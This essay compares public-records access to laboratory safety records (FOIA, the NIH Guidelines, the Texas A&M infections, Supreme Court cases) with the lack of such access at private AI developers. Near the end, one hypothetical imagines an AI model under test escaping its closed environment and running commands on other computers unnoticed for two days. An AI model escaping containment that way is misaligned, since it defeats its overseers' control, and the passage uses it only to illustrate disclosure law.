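# Why public-records access to laboratories has no equivalent at private AI companies

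## What lets an outsider obtain a laboratory's safety records?

Public-records laws give people outside government a right to see documents that government bodies hold. The main one in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which dates from 1966 and covers federal executive agencies. The states have similar laws for state agencies and public universities. Journalists and campaigners use these laws to request records on many subjects, including the safety of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Much of that work takes place in government laboratories and universities, or depends on government grants, so outsiders can often obtain the records by request.

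Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are private in the sense that they are outside government, whether or not their shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to answer records requests from the public. The public learns of accidents at these companies from what they choose to publish, from insiders, and from outsiders who find out by other means. Access to records depends on who pays for the work and who holds the documents. The field of research matters little, because a privately funded biotechnology company is almost as closed as an AI company.

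### How a records request works

FOIA, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, requires "each agency" to make records available on request to "any person", including people who are not US citizens. The request has to be in writing and describe the records well enough for staff to find them. No central office handles requests, so the requester must work out which agency is likely to have the records. That agency searches what it already holds, but does not have to create new records, analyse data or answer questions. A requester can therefore obtain an accident report only if somebody has already written one.

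The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, plus up to ten more in unusual circumstances, though the documents may follow later. The National Security Archive warns that a reply often takes months or years. A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to rule. After that, the requester can sue in federal court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester may sue at once, according to the law firm FOIA Advocates. The judge considers the dispute afresh and may read the documents in private, and the agency must justify what it withheld. The court may also order the government to pay the legal costs of a requester who substantially wins.

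Agencies can withhold information under nine exemptions. The most important for laboratories cover classified national-security information, material that another federal law forbids agencies to release, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, privileged internal deliberations, and personal privacy. An exemption rarely justifies withholding a whole document, since the agency should black out the protected passages and release the rest where it reasonably can.

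Congress wrote FOIA to let people monitor the government, and its fee rules reflect that purpose. Journalists and non-commercial researchers pay only for copying, and an agency must waive or reduce the charge when disclosure would add significantly to public understanding of "the operations or activities of the government". FOIA covers information about a private organisation only if it appears in an agency's files, and the document must also count as an agency record, a question that courts have had to settle.

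State laws follow the same pattern, but the access they give can differ a good deal. Texas A&M University is subject to state law, not FOIA. According to its entry in the files of Rise for Animals, an advocacy group that collects records on animal research, anyone may request records, and the university has ten business days to give an initial response. If it wants to withhold something, it usually asks the state's attorney general for a ruling first. The group complains that the attorney general almost always agrees with the university, and that Texas exempts all records of the committees that oversee animal experiments. Virginia's act guarantees access to the state's own citizens, as Virginia Tech explains in its policy on committee records.

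### Three sources of openness

An outsider can obtain a laboratory's safety records if the laboratory is a public body, if a funder or regulator holds reports about it, or if its funding terms require it to disclose them. Many laboratories meet more than one of these conditions.

Safety records are simplest to obtain when the laboratory is public. A federal laboratory is part of an agency and so is subject to FOIA, while a state university is subject to its state's public-records law. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know has used both routes. Its collection, *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*, holds 43 pages from Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a federal site, and more than 1,400 pages from three state universities (Washington State, the University of California, Davis, and the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston). The Davis minutes go back to 2005.

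Public-records requests can also reach a private institution's safety reports when a government funder holds them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's biomedical research, attaches safety rules called the NIH Guidelines to its grants. The rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning engineered genetic material and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain it. Under the April 2024 text, an institution that takes NIH support for any such research must follow the rules for all such research done there, whoever pays for the particular project.

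An institution under the Guidelines must report significant problems, violations, and significant research-related accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days. Events that it must report immediately include an overt exposure at biosafety level 2 and a potential exposure at levels 3 and 4, the two strictest of the four containment levels. The public can obtain these incident reports through FOIA, according to NIH (2026), which compares the present rules with a proposed replacement. This includes reports from private universities, because NIH's copies are federal records. However, the institution first judges which accidents are significant, and a requester cannot get a report from NIH that NIH never received.

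Regulators also hold reports, but the law may keep them from the public. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could pose a severe threat to public health and safety, or to animals and plants. The U.S. Code section *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which covers threats to human health, requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent to register, accept inspection and promptly report theft or loss. There are exemptions, for instance for clinical laboratories that find an agent in a patient's specimen. The requirements apply regardless of who funds the work. Of the 230 entities registered in 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program classed 17% as commercial and 5% as private.

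The same section bars the federal agencies involved from disclosing registration papers, or any notice of a release, theft or loss, under FOIA. They must also withhold the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or its agents if they find that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. Congress can still demand all of these records. A records request generally succeeds only if a government body holds the document, and under the select-agent rules it can fail even then. The ban covers only federal agencies, so state law decides whether a state university must release its own copy of a notice.

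The remaining source of openness is a promise the institution makes in return for its grant. The NIH Guidelines require each institution to set up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews proposed experiments, sets the level of containment and deals with accidents and violations. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The institution must give the committee's minutes to anyone who asks, and since June 2025 it has had to post new minutes online.

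Biosafety committee minutes show more of a laboratory's ordinary running than accident reports do. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, they must name the lead scientist and the project, record the containment conditions, confirm that staff have been trained, and give the committee's reasons for its decisions. An institution may black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not the names of scientists or agents that are already widely available elsewhere. A draft template from NIH (2026) would also have every committee list incidents and inspection results, or state that it has nothing to report. The template's sample entry describes an injury from a needle used on a mouse exposed to a dangerous pathogen.

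The NIH Guidelines can give outsiders access to records that other laws do not. Carnegie Mellon is a private university, so neither FOIA nor Pennsylvania's ordinary duties on state agencies apply to it. Its *Public's Request for Minutes and Comments Regarding the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2013) nevertheless commits it to provide minutes on request, citing the Guidelines as the reason. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Guidelines for Confidentiality of Records and Access Requests IBC* treats the committee's records as generally confidential but makes an exception for minutes, also citing the NIH Guidelines. Someone from another state could likewise cite them when requesting minutes from Virginia Tech, because Virginia's public-records act refers only to Virginians.

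Enforcement is weaker than under FOIA because the Guidelines give a requester who is refused records no right to appeal or sue. Anyone may report a breach to NIH, which can suspend or end an institution's funding for research covered by the Guidelines, or require advance approval of its projects. A broader policy may soon replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover laboratory research with biohazards generally, engineered or natural, at any institution with NIH funding.

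### Five institutions compared

The table shows how the three sources apply to five kinds of institution, assuming that the federal laboratory and both universities do research under the NIH Guidelines.

| Institution | Is it a public body? | Does a funder or regulator hold reports about it? | Does its funding oblige it to disclose? | What can an outsider demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal laboratory | Yes, under FOIA | Yes | Yes | The laboratory's own records, subject to exemptions, plus committee minutes and incident reports |
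| State university with NIH grants | Yes, under state law | Yes | Yes | Much the same, subject to the state's exemptions |
| Private university with NIH grants | No | Yes | Yes | Minutes from the university and incident reports from NIH, but not its other internal records |
| Privately funded biotechnology company | No | Only where a specific law requires reports; select-agent notices are closed to FOIA requests | No | Little beyond what agencies happen to hold and may release |
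| Frontier AI developer | No | California receives reports of some incidents, closed to records requests | No | Little beyond what agencies happen to hold and may release |

A private university that has taken NIH money must make its minutes available to the public and send NIH reports that the public can request. A biotechnology company without NIH funding may grow the same virus in the same kind of room, but NIH only encourages it to follow the Guidelines. If the company accepts an NIH grant for such research, it has the same obligations as the university, because the Guidelines define an institution as any public or private entity.

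The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector, the closed part of biology. The report adds that reporting rules vary between institutions and that no single repository collects the incidents, so nobody can compare the accident records of private and public laboratories.

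Whether FOIA covers a company's papers can depend on custody, as one procedure in the Guidelines shows. A company outside the rules that wants to send NIH data voluntarily, but worries that a FOIA request would expose them, can first ask NIH whether it would have to release them. During the review, the papers are marked as the company's property, on loan, and NIH keeps them apart from its own files and makes no copies. If the company dislikes the answer, it can take everything back. FOIA does not cover the papers while they are on loan, but it does, subject to the exemptions, once NIH files them.

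Frontier AI developers are in the same position as privately funded biotechnology companies. Some sell services to the government, but those sales do not carry the duties of an NIH research grant, and no funder requires an AI company to keep a safety committee with public minutes. The position has begun to change only for reports that the government holds. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. However, the act exempts those reports from California's public-records law, much as Congress closed the notices about select agents to the public.

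### Who decides what comes out

Safety information leaves an organisation through disclosure channels such as records requests, reporting duties, audits and leaks. These channels differ most in who decides what is disclosed.

A right of access lets the outsider choose the subject. The organisation cannot refuse because it thinks the matter is trivial or embarrassing. Officials first decide what to release, and a judge can overrule them. The outsider does need some idea that a record exists and where it is held.

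Under a reporting duty, lawmakers or regulators, rather than outsiders, define in advance which events must be reported. The organisation then decides whether a given event meets the definition. The report goes to an authority, and the public can see it only if another rule allows it. NIH incident reports and select-agent notices are both mandatory, but a requester can obtain only the NIH reports.

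In an audit, the examiner decides what to look at, within a scope that someone else may have set. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, examines federal agencies and programmes and publishes its findings. A consultant invited by a company works on terms the company has accepted, and those terms can determine who reads the findings.

A leak depends on one or a few insiders, who choose which documents to release, when, and to whom, often at some risk to their careers. Outsiders cannot obtain a leak on demand, and when one comes they may have no way to find out what the insider left out.

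## What have public-records requests revealed about laboratory accidents?

Public-records requests have exposed infections, accidents and safety violations that US laboratories kept from the public and, in some cases, from their regulators. The best-documented case is from Texas A&M, a state university whose laboratories worked with select agents. In 2006 a worker there caught a serious infection in the laboratory. The university reported it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that oversaw this work, only after a campaign group learned of it a year later.

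### The infections at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker helped with an experiment that exposed mice to a mist of *Brucella*. In people, these bacteria cause brucellosis, a flu-like illness that in severe cases reaches the central nervous system. The worker normally handled tuberculosis and was neither trained nor federally approved to work with *Brucella*. Her protective glasses did not fit tightly, and the bacteria entered through her eyes, probably while she was cleaning the equipment, according to GAO's testimony to Congress in October 2007.

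She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She remembered the experiment only after a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood. The state's public health laboratory confirmed *Brucella* on 16 April 2006, and she told the university. Federal rules required the university to notify the CDC immediately and file a formal report within seven days, but it did neither.

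By then Texas A&M also knew that other workers had tested positive for Q fever, which is caused by another select agent, *Coxiella burnetii*. On 3 April a hospital had telephoned a professor and the university's biosafety officer to report positive tests for three people in the professor's laboratory. According to the Sunshine Project's June 2007 press release, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*, the officer informed the co-chairs of the university's biosafety committee. One of them was the professor in charge of the *Brucella* research. The committee's minutes do not mention the tests.

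In November 2006, GAO staff visited Texas A&M during a study of high-containment laboratories and asked whether any worker there had ever been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about such incidents were at the meeting, and none spoke up.

### How Edward Hammond obtained the records

Edward Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small non-profit in Austin, Texas, that monitored research on biological weapons agents. In October 2006, he began requesting records from Texas A&M under the state's public-records law, the Texas Public Information Act.

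The university asked the state's attorney general to let it withhold some of the documents. It missed the deadline, so under Texas law it needed a compelling reason to keep anything secret. The Attorney General of Texas (2007) ruled on 31 January that the university could black out the specific locations of toxins and some employees' personal details, but had to release nearly everything else in dispute, including general descriptions of its laboratories.

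The group found the first sign of the infection by chance, according to a fuller GAO report from September 2009. While reading documents about something else, which it had obtained under the Texas law, it noticed that the university had failed to report a case. Hammond then demanded records about the case itself. Late on 10 April 2007, Texas A&M released the e-mails that confirmed the failure, according to the news site Scoop. The university notified the CDC that month.

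When Hammond asked for the university's accident records, it first sent a single page. After several months of correspondence and the involvement of the county's district attorney, the university released about 3,000 pages that it had at first said did not exist. These figures come from Hammond's *Proliferation of Laboratories Handling Biological Weapons Agents* (2007), written testimony to a House subcommittee.

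By June 2007, Hammond had received only a few e-mails about the *Brucella* and Q fever cases, and no accident report on either. Yet in August the biosafety officer told GAO that he had investigated the *Brucella* infection and written a report. GAO's copy was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy.

Accounts differ on when the CDC learned of the Q fever cases at Texas A&M. Hammond obtained records of the positive tests on 25 June 2007 and announced that the university had still not reported them. The next day, CDC officials told the Dallas Morning News (2007) that they had received no documentation. But GAO found that the university had filed the required form on 24 April, after CDC inspectors came across the test results in clinical records. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease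 Reports*, a university official also dated the report to April and said that university policy had not previously required reporting exposure alone. If GAO's date is right, the CDC already knew about the cases when Hammond's requests made them public.

### What the inspectors had missed

CDC inspectors visited Texas A&M on 22 February 2006, 13 days after the *Brucella* accident. They recorded 47 departures from the rules but none of the violations that were discovered later. They could hardly have discovered the infection, since the worker did not yet feel ill. Hammond also blames them for missing the 2006 Q fever exposures, but the hospital did not report the positive tests until April.

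Inspectors could already have found other problems. According to Hammond, a researcher had been pricked by a *Brucella*-contaminated needle in 2004, and a chamber for aerosol experiments had poor ventilation. The university was also spraying *Brucella* without CDC approval. It had not told the CDC about these experiments, so the inspectors had no reason to check the plans or the training of the people involved.

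The inspectors learned much more once they had a specific reason to look. When they returned in April 2007, they found the Q fever tests. The CDC's investigation also uncovered missing vials and animals, and more cases of unauthorised people handling select agents. Hammond could not have discovered all this alone, because a records request does not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory or read its workers' medical files. But the request had forced the university to admit an infection it had not disclosed even when GAO asked directly, and the admission brought the inspectors back.

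On 20 April 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M University to stop work with *Brucella*, and on 30 June it extended the order to all select agents. The wider order affected five laboratories and 120 employees, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007). A CDC spokesman told CIDRAP News, a University of Minnesota service, that the agency had never before issued such a broad suspension (*CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). The Sunshine Project obtained and published the order. After a five-day site review in July, the CDC issued a 21-page report on 31 August and kept the suspension in place, the American Veterinary Medical Association reported in *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The university's health and safety manager then resigned.

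In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine, the largest ever under the select-agent rules. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services could seek up to $500,000 per violation and counted more than a dozen, though the university disputed the number. The inspector general's official list of penalties, *Select Agents and Toxins*, identifies the offender only as "A Texas University" and dates the settlement 16 August 2008. The settlement included no finding of liability, but when reporters asked whether the university acknowledged the safety breaches, its president replied "Essentially, yes", according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

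Hammond doubted that the fine would deter other institutions much. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) quotes him as saying that the publicity had hurt the university most. That publicity depended on the records, since the government's list of penalties did not name the university.

### The University of Texas and other institutions

After the Texas A&M case, Hammond asked other institutions for all their records of possible or actual exposures since 2000. The replies from the University of Texas system, which is separate from Texas A&M, varied widely. Katsnelson's September 2007 article, *Texas universities bombing biosafety?*, says the Austin campus had failed to report 10 of its 13 incidents over seven years. It does not say how many of those 10 the law required the campus to report.

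One of the Austin incidents happened in April 2006, in a laboratory that handled genetically engineered crosses between H5N1 bird flu and a human flu virus. A centrifuge malfunctioned and somebody made a mistake. The university put the researcher on medication, and closed and decontaminated the laboratory. According to Hammond, the university did not report the incident to the federal government and later gave conflicting accounts of it.

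Two other University of Texas institutions had reported their accidents to the CDC as the law required. In April 2007, a centrifuge problem at the Health Science Center in Houston exposed several workers to anthrax. The same month, three workers at the San Antonio campus repaired faulty air filters without respirators or gloves in a laboratory that studied tularemia, a bacterial disease.

Both reports came after the Texas A&M story broke, and both institutions told Hammond they had no earlier records of incidents with these kinds of agents, not even false alarms. Two more University of Texas institutions, the El Paso campus and a health centre in Tyler, said they had no exposure records for a seven-year period. Hammond found this hard to believe and suspected that such institutions either failed to record accidents or were withholding records, as Texas A&M had done at first.

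Hammond believed the publicity had made laboratories more honest. The Associated Press found that accident reports to the CDC were rising in 2007, and Hammond counted at least seven that year from Texas alone. Texas A&M itself began to report its accidents and release the documents without resistance. The timing supports Hammond's view, though a rise in reports could also mean more accidents.

The Sunshine Project also collected the minutes of biosafety committees across the country, which showed problems that official checks had missed. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, an exhaust fan failed in March 2005 and workers breathed air contaminated with tuberculosis. Somebody had turned off the alarm that should have warned them. The US Army had inspected and approved the laboratory a month earlier. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, researchers handled complete genetic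 copies of the Ebola virus at biosafety level 3, although the NIH Guidelines called for level 4. The local committee had approved the work, and NIH was funding it.

U.S. Right to Know continues to collect such records, adding 244 pages of minutes from the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston in July 2025. The coverage depends on what the group has requested and received. Its minutes from the University of California, Davis, for example, cover only 2005 and 2013 to 2017. The group arranges the files by institution and batch, so anyone looking for accidents has to read through them.

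Journalists have also used public records to uncover laboratory accidents. USA Today's investigations in 2014 and 2015 reported hundreds of them at laboratories across the United States. Requests about coronavirus research have produced diplomatic papers as well as laboratory records. Judicial Watch, for example, sued under FOIA and obtained a 2018 US embassy cable about a shortage of trained staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

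### Why federal select-agent records reveal less

On 25 January 2022, Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, asked the U.S. Department of Agriculture for all its records on accidents, investigations and penalties involving select agents. It received 25 redacted pages, which it describes in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses and Violations at U.S. Biosafety Laboratories*.

The pages include the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a letter of 11 March that ordered an institution to stop all work with select agents immediately. The institution had reported discrepancies in its stocks in January 2019, late 2020 and January 2021, despite repeated assurances that it had retrained its staff. Officials blacked out the institution's name and the details of each incident, so people living nearby could not tell from the letter that it concerned a laboratory in their town.

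The released pages also contain annual totals that officials sent to Congress. Laboratories reported 8 losses and 193 releases of select agents in 2018, 13 losses and 219 releases in 2019, and 13 losses and 158 releases in 2020. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, even if nothing leaves the building. In 2018, 138 of the 193 releases involved somebody handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. The reports mention no thefts and only one illness, in a worker who caught *Coxiella burnetii* and recovered. These figures show how common accidents are and what causes them, but not where they happen.

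Much of this secrecy comes from the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, in which Congress banned the release of select-agent registrations and accident notices under FOIA. Some secrecy is justified because a thief or terrorist could use a list of which laboratory holds which agent. Hammond accepted that laboratories should black out room numbers and details of their security systems. But he argued that the CDC went much further than the law allowed, usually refusing any request about select agents without searching for the records.

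In autumn 2007 the CDC would not confirm or deny that its report on Texas A&M existed, although the report was already on the Dallas Morning News website. Hammond had appealed earlier refusals without success, and the Sunshine Project could not afford to sue.

Texas law protects the specific location of a dangerous agent, but the attorney general made universities justify withholding anything else. In a 2009 case, the university in Galveston wanted to withhold agreements about samples it had sent to other laboratories. It argued that it had been acting for the federal government and that some of the agreements promised confidentiality. The Attorney General of Texas (2009) rejected both arguments. Under its contract with the government, the university was not acting as a federal agent, and a public body cannot override the records law by promising confidentiality. The university could black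 out only the locations of select agents. These narrow limits on secrecy help explain why Hammond learned so much more from Texas A&M than from the CDC, even though both held records of the same events.

### The practical limits of records requests

Records requests can reveal only what institutions wrote down. In 2006 the Sunshine Project asked every biosafety committee registered with NIH for three years of minutes, then studied 100 institutions that had laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher. The minutes at 73 of them did not routinely name the organisms researchers were using. The group could confirm for only two institutions that the committee had reviewed every federal grant for level 3 work that the group could identify.

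Some committees barely existed. Utah State University said that its committee had approved at least 48 projects before it was organised. The committee held its first meeting, an emergency one, after Hammond asked for the minutes. Requests can therefore expose a lack of oversight, but not accidents that nobody recorded. They can also make careful institutions look worse than careless ones. Hammond warned that most of the accidents on his list came from places that had been relatively open about them.

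Written records can also be lost. In the Galveston case, the university said Hurricane Ike had destroyed many of its paper and electronic documents.

Even when records exist, they may arrive late and heavily redacted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal site in California, took nearly 17 months to answer a request for its committee's minutes. The minutes suggested serious problems with its equipment and its handling of dangerous agents, but they were too heavily redacted for Hammond to tell what had gone wrong. Few groups can keep pursuing records for long. The Sunshine Project filed more than 1,000 requests but suspended operations in February 2008, the same month that Texas A&M announced its fine.

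Private institutions can often refuse records requests altogether. The Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research in San Antonio ran the country's only private biosafety level 4 laboratory. When Hammond asked for its committee's minutes in 2004, it sent one page of project titles covering more than four years. When Hammond asked again in 2006, it sent another single page.

Companies revealed even less. Hammond surveyed the 20 leading US biotechnology companies. Five had a committee registered with NIH, and only two released their minutes. Both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a local ordinance requires companies to follow the NIH Guidelines. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to provide minutes. By September 2007, eight had released at least some, while 17 had left the NIH register without releasing any. Companies that had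 registered voluntarily could avoid the duty to disclose by leaving.

Finally, a requester has to know what to ask for. Hammond tried to avoid this problem by requesting every record of an exposure over several years, without naming a particular accident. But outsiders can't easily check an institution's claim that it has no such records, and Texas A&M's first reply to a request of this kind was one page long. The *Brucella* infection came to light because the Sunshine Project happened to notice a sign of it in documents about something else and could then ask about it.

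## Why does the right to records stop at a private company?

The biotechnology companies that refused Hammond's requests did not break any public-records law. FOIA does not require a private company to answer requests, because the company is not an agency. Its accident report is not an agency record unless a federal agency has obtained a copy, and even then the agency can often withhold it as confidential business information.

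### What makes a document an agency record

FOIA's definition of an agency covers executive and military departments, corporations that the government owns or controls, other bodies in the executive branch, and independent regulators. When Congress amended the definition in 1974, its negotiators said they did not mean to include corporations that receive public money but are neither chartered nor controlled by the government. The law does not define "agency record", so the courts had to define it.

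The test they use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). Tax Analysts published a weekly magazine on tax law and wanted copies of the federal district courts' tax rulings. It had been asking the clerks of about 90 courts for them, but about a quarter of the time the clerks ignored its requests or were slow to respond. The Department of Justice received all the rulings because it represented the government in nearly every civil tax case, so Tax Analysts requested them from the department. The department refused, arguing among other things that a court is not an agency.

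The Supreme Court ordered the department to release the rulings. It held that a document is an agency record if an agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document if it came into possession of it in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. It does not matter who wrote the document or whether FOIA applies to the author. A company's accident report can therefore become an agency record, just as a court's ruling can.

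The requirement of control excludes papers that merely happen to be in a government building. When Henry Kissinger was secretary of state, his office at the State Department held notes of telephone calls from his time as national security adviser. The Supreme Court decided in an earlier case that the notes were not the department's records, because the department had not written, filed or used them. NIH appears to rely on the same requirement when it holds a company's papers on loan, apart from its own files.

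### When the government pays for records but does not collect them

The question is harder when an agency has paid for a private organisation's work and could demand its records but has not. Between 1961 and 1978, the federal government gave about $15 million to a private group of doctors and scientists to compare treatments for diabetes. The group followed more than 1,000 patients for five to eight years and generated over 55 million records. In 1970 it reported that tolbutamide, a common diabetes drug, increased the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later proposed warning labels.

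Other diabetes doctors doubted the findings and asked for the raw data. When the group refused, the doctors filed a FOIA request with the federal health department. The department had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of them, but had never done either. The doctors argued that the data were agency records because the government had funded and supervised the study, because the department could have obtained the data, and because regulators had relied on the results.

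The doctors lost 7–2 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). The majority reasoned that Congress had deliberately left private grantees out of the definition of an agency, so it could hardly have meant to open their files through a broad reading of "agency records". The department's right to take the data was not enough, because FOIA covers only records that an agency has "in fact obtained". Forcing the department to collect the data would in effect make it create a new agency record, which FOIA does not require. The regulators' reliance on the study did not make the data agency records either, because no agency had first obtained the data.

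The justices also worried about how many documents would be affected. The government has a legal right to see papers belonging to taxpayers, financial firms and most employers. If that right alone made papers subject to FOIA, anyone could request a vast quantity of private documents. The institute that funded the diabetes study had some 18,000 grants outstanding. By the same reasoning, if Congress gave a regulator the power to inspect a frontier AI developer's files, the public could request only the documents that the regulator actually took.

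A small part of the diabetes data did become available in this way. The FDA audited the study and copied a sample of the records, and the doctors could see those copies.

Justice William Brennan dissented and would have released the rest. He thought courts should ask how important a document was for understanding the government's decisions and how closely the agency was connected with it, including who had paid for it and who had supervised the work. He warned that secrecy in private organisations serving the government could harm democracy as much as secrecy in the agencies. But even he accepted that FOIA gives the public no claim to a document that only helps explain how a private organisation works. Under his test, a developer's accident report would probably remain private unless an agency had based a decision on it.

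Companies that work for the government under contract are mostly outside FOIA too. Sekera and Agostino (2017), in *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors*, reviewed the cases in the Justice Department's FOIA manuals and found that courts had usually refused access to records that contractors kept themselves. In one rare exception, a contractor had surveyed teenage smoking for the health department, which closely supervised the work, restricted the contractor's use of the data and relied on the results to set policy. The court treated the data tapes as agency records because the department had "constructive control" of them, even though the contractor had the tapes.

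An agency that buys an AI model would not normally gain that much control over the company's internal safety records. The argument for public access would be stronger for records of a safety test that the agency had commissioned and directed.

### Congress's partial answer to Forsham

Lawmakers introduced bills to extend FOIA to federal grantees in every Congress from the early 1970s until the time of Forsham, but none got out of committee. A dispute over air pollution eventually led Congress to pass a much narrower change.

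In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter air-quality standards, drawing on an NIH-funded Harvard study that linked fine particles to ill health. Industry groups asked for the data, but the researchers refused because they had promised their subjects confidentiality. Senator Richard Shelby then added a provision to a 1998 spending law, without any congressional hearings, that required agencies to make "all data produced under an award" available through FOIA.

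The White House budget office, which had to implement the Shelby Amendment, interpreted it narrowly. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Intangible property*, a grantee must hand over research data only if they relate to published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law. An agency that receives a FOIA request for such data must obtain them from the grantee and may charge the requester for the cost. The rule excludes trade secrets, medical files, draft papers and messages between colleagues. The National Academies noted that the original version did not cover federally funded research by for-profit companies.

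Scientists had pressed for some of these limits. *Letter by National Academy of Sciences President Bruce Alberts* argued that excluding drafts and correspondence was necessary to rule out "fishing expeditions" through researchers' files. Supporters of the amendment replied that taxpayers had paid for the data and that mistakes in them could lead to expensive regulation. The amendment had less effect than either side expected. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* found that requesters did not seem to use the provision often.

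The amendment shows that Congress can extend FOIA to documents an agency has never held. But it would rarely help someone looking for records of accidents. The rule defines research data as the facts other scientists need to check a published finding, and a report on a laboratory infection or a security failure seldom qualifies.

### Confidential business information

Once an agency has a company's document, the company's main protection is FOIA's fourth exemption. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". The law does not define "confidential", and court decisions since 1992 have broadened its meaning.

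From 1974, courts followed a ruling about the financial records of businesses operating in national parks. It allowed an agency to withhold a company's information if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or substantially harm the company's competitive position. The law required the park businesses to supply their records, so the first ground did not apply and the agency had to show competitive harm.

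The next change concerned accident reports from nuclear power stations. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected candid accounts of safety problems from staff and circulated them among its members. It also gave the reports to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that they not be passed on without the institute's consent. A campaign group asked for the reports under FOIA.

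In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group, seven to four. It kept the 1974 test for withholding information that companies had to provide, but made information they volunteered easier to withhold. An agency could withhold a voluntary submission if the company would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent.

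The case for protecting voluntary reports is that companies may otherwise stop sending them. But the nuclear arrangement may have left the public unaware of safety problems that the power companies knew about. GAO found in 1991 that, on about 12 occasions in two years, the regulator had not issued a public safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry. The same could happen when an AI developer privately tells the government about an accident, or in voluntary reviews such as those in the federal AI review framework, the subject of a 2026 lawsuit.

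In 2019 the Supreme Court widened the exemption for compulsory submissions too. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each of roughly 321,000 shops received from the food-stamp programme every year. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they found its predictions of competitive harm speculative. The Supreme Court reversed them in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media and dropped the requirement to show competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

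The Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is always necessary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider whether there was one, and to accept an implied assurance, such as an agency's long history of protecting similar information. Under the same guidance, an agency can keep reports open by telling companies in advance that it will publish what they send, because the information is then no longer confidential once the agency receives it.

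The exemption still has limits. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld an order to release reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces. It held that figures on employees' race and ethnicity are not "commercial" information, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025). A 2016 amendment to FOIA also stops agencies from withholding most kinds of exempt information unless they reasonably foresee harm from its release, and courts have had to work out how this fits with the Argus Leader ruling.

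Even so, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Corporate Control of Public Information* (2023) concludes that agencies can now withhold business information that would have been public before 2019. Its author is general counsel of the newsroom that brought the workforce case, and so has a stake in the argument, but the conclusion follows from the test in the Argus Leader ruling. Most companies keep their accident reports private, and under that test this practice is a large part of the case for withholding them.

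### One accident report in four places

Suppose an AI model under test gets out of its closed environment and runs commands on other computers. An employee writes a report on what happened, which safeguard failed and why nobody noticed for two days. Whether an outsider can obtain the report depends on who holds it.

If the employee works at a state university, the report is a public record under state law. The university must release it on request unless an exemption applies. It could probably black out network details that would help an intruder, and some states also protect unfinished research. But it would have to give a legal reason for each deletion, and the requester could challenge the deletions.

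The public has no right to the same report if it is held by a private university with a federal research grant. Under Forsham, neither the grant nor the funder's right to inspect the university's files makes the report an agency record. The Shelby Amendment does not cover the report either, because nobody needs it to check a published finding. The result would change if the grant required the university to send accident reports to the agency, as the NIH Guidelines do for accidents involving engineered pathogens.

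An AI company can ignore the request because it is not an agency, and there may be no grant through which an agency could have obtained the report. This is true however serious the accident was, and whether or not it affected people outside the company.

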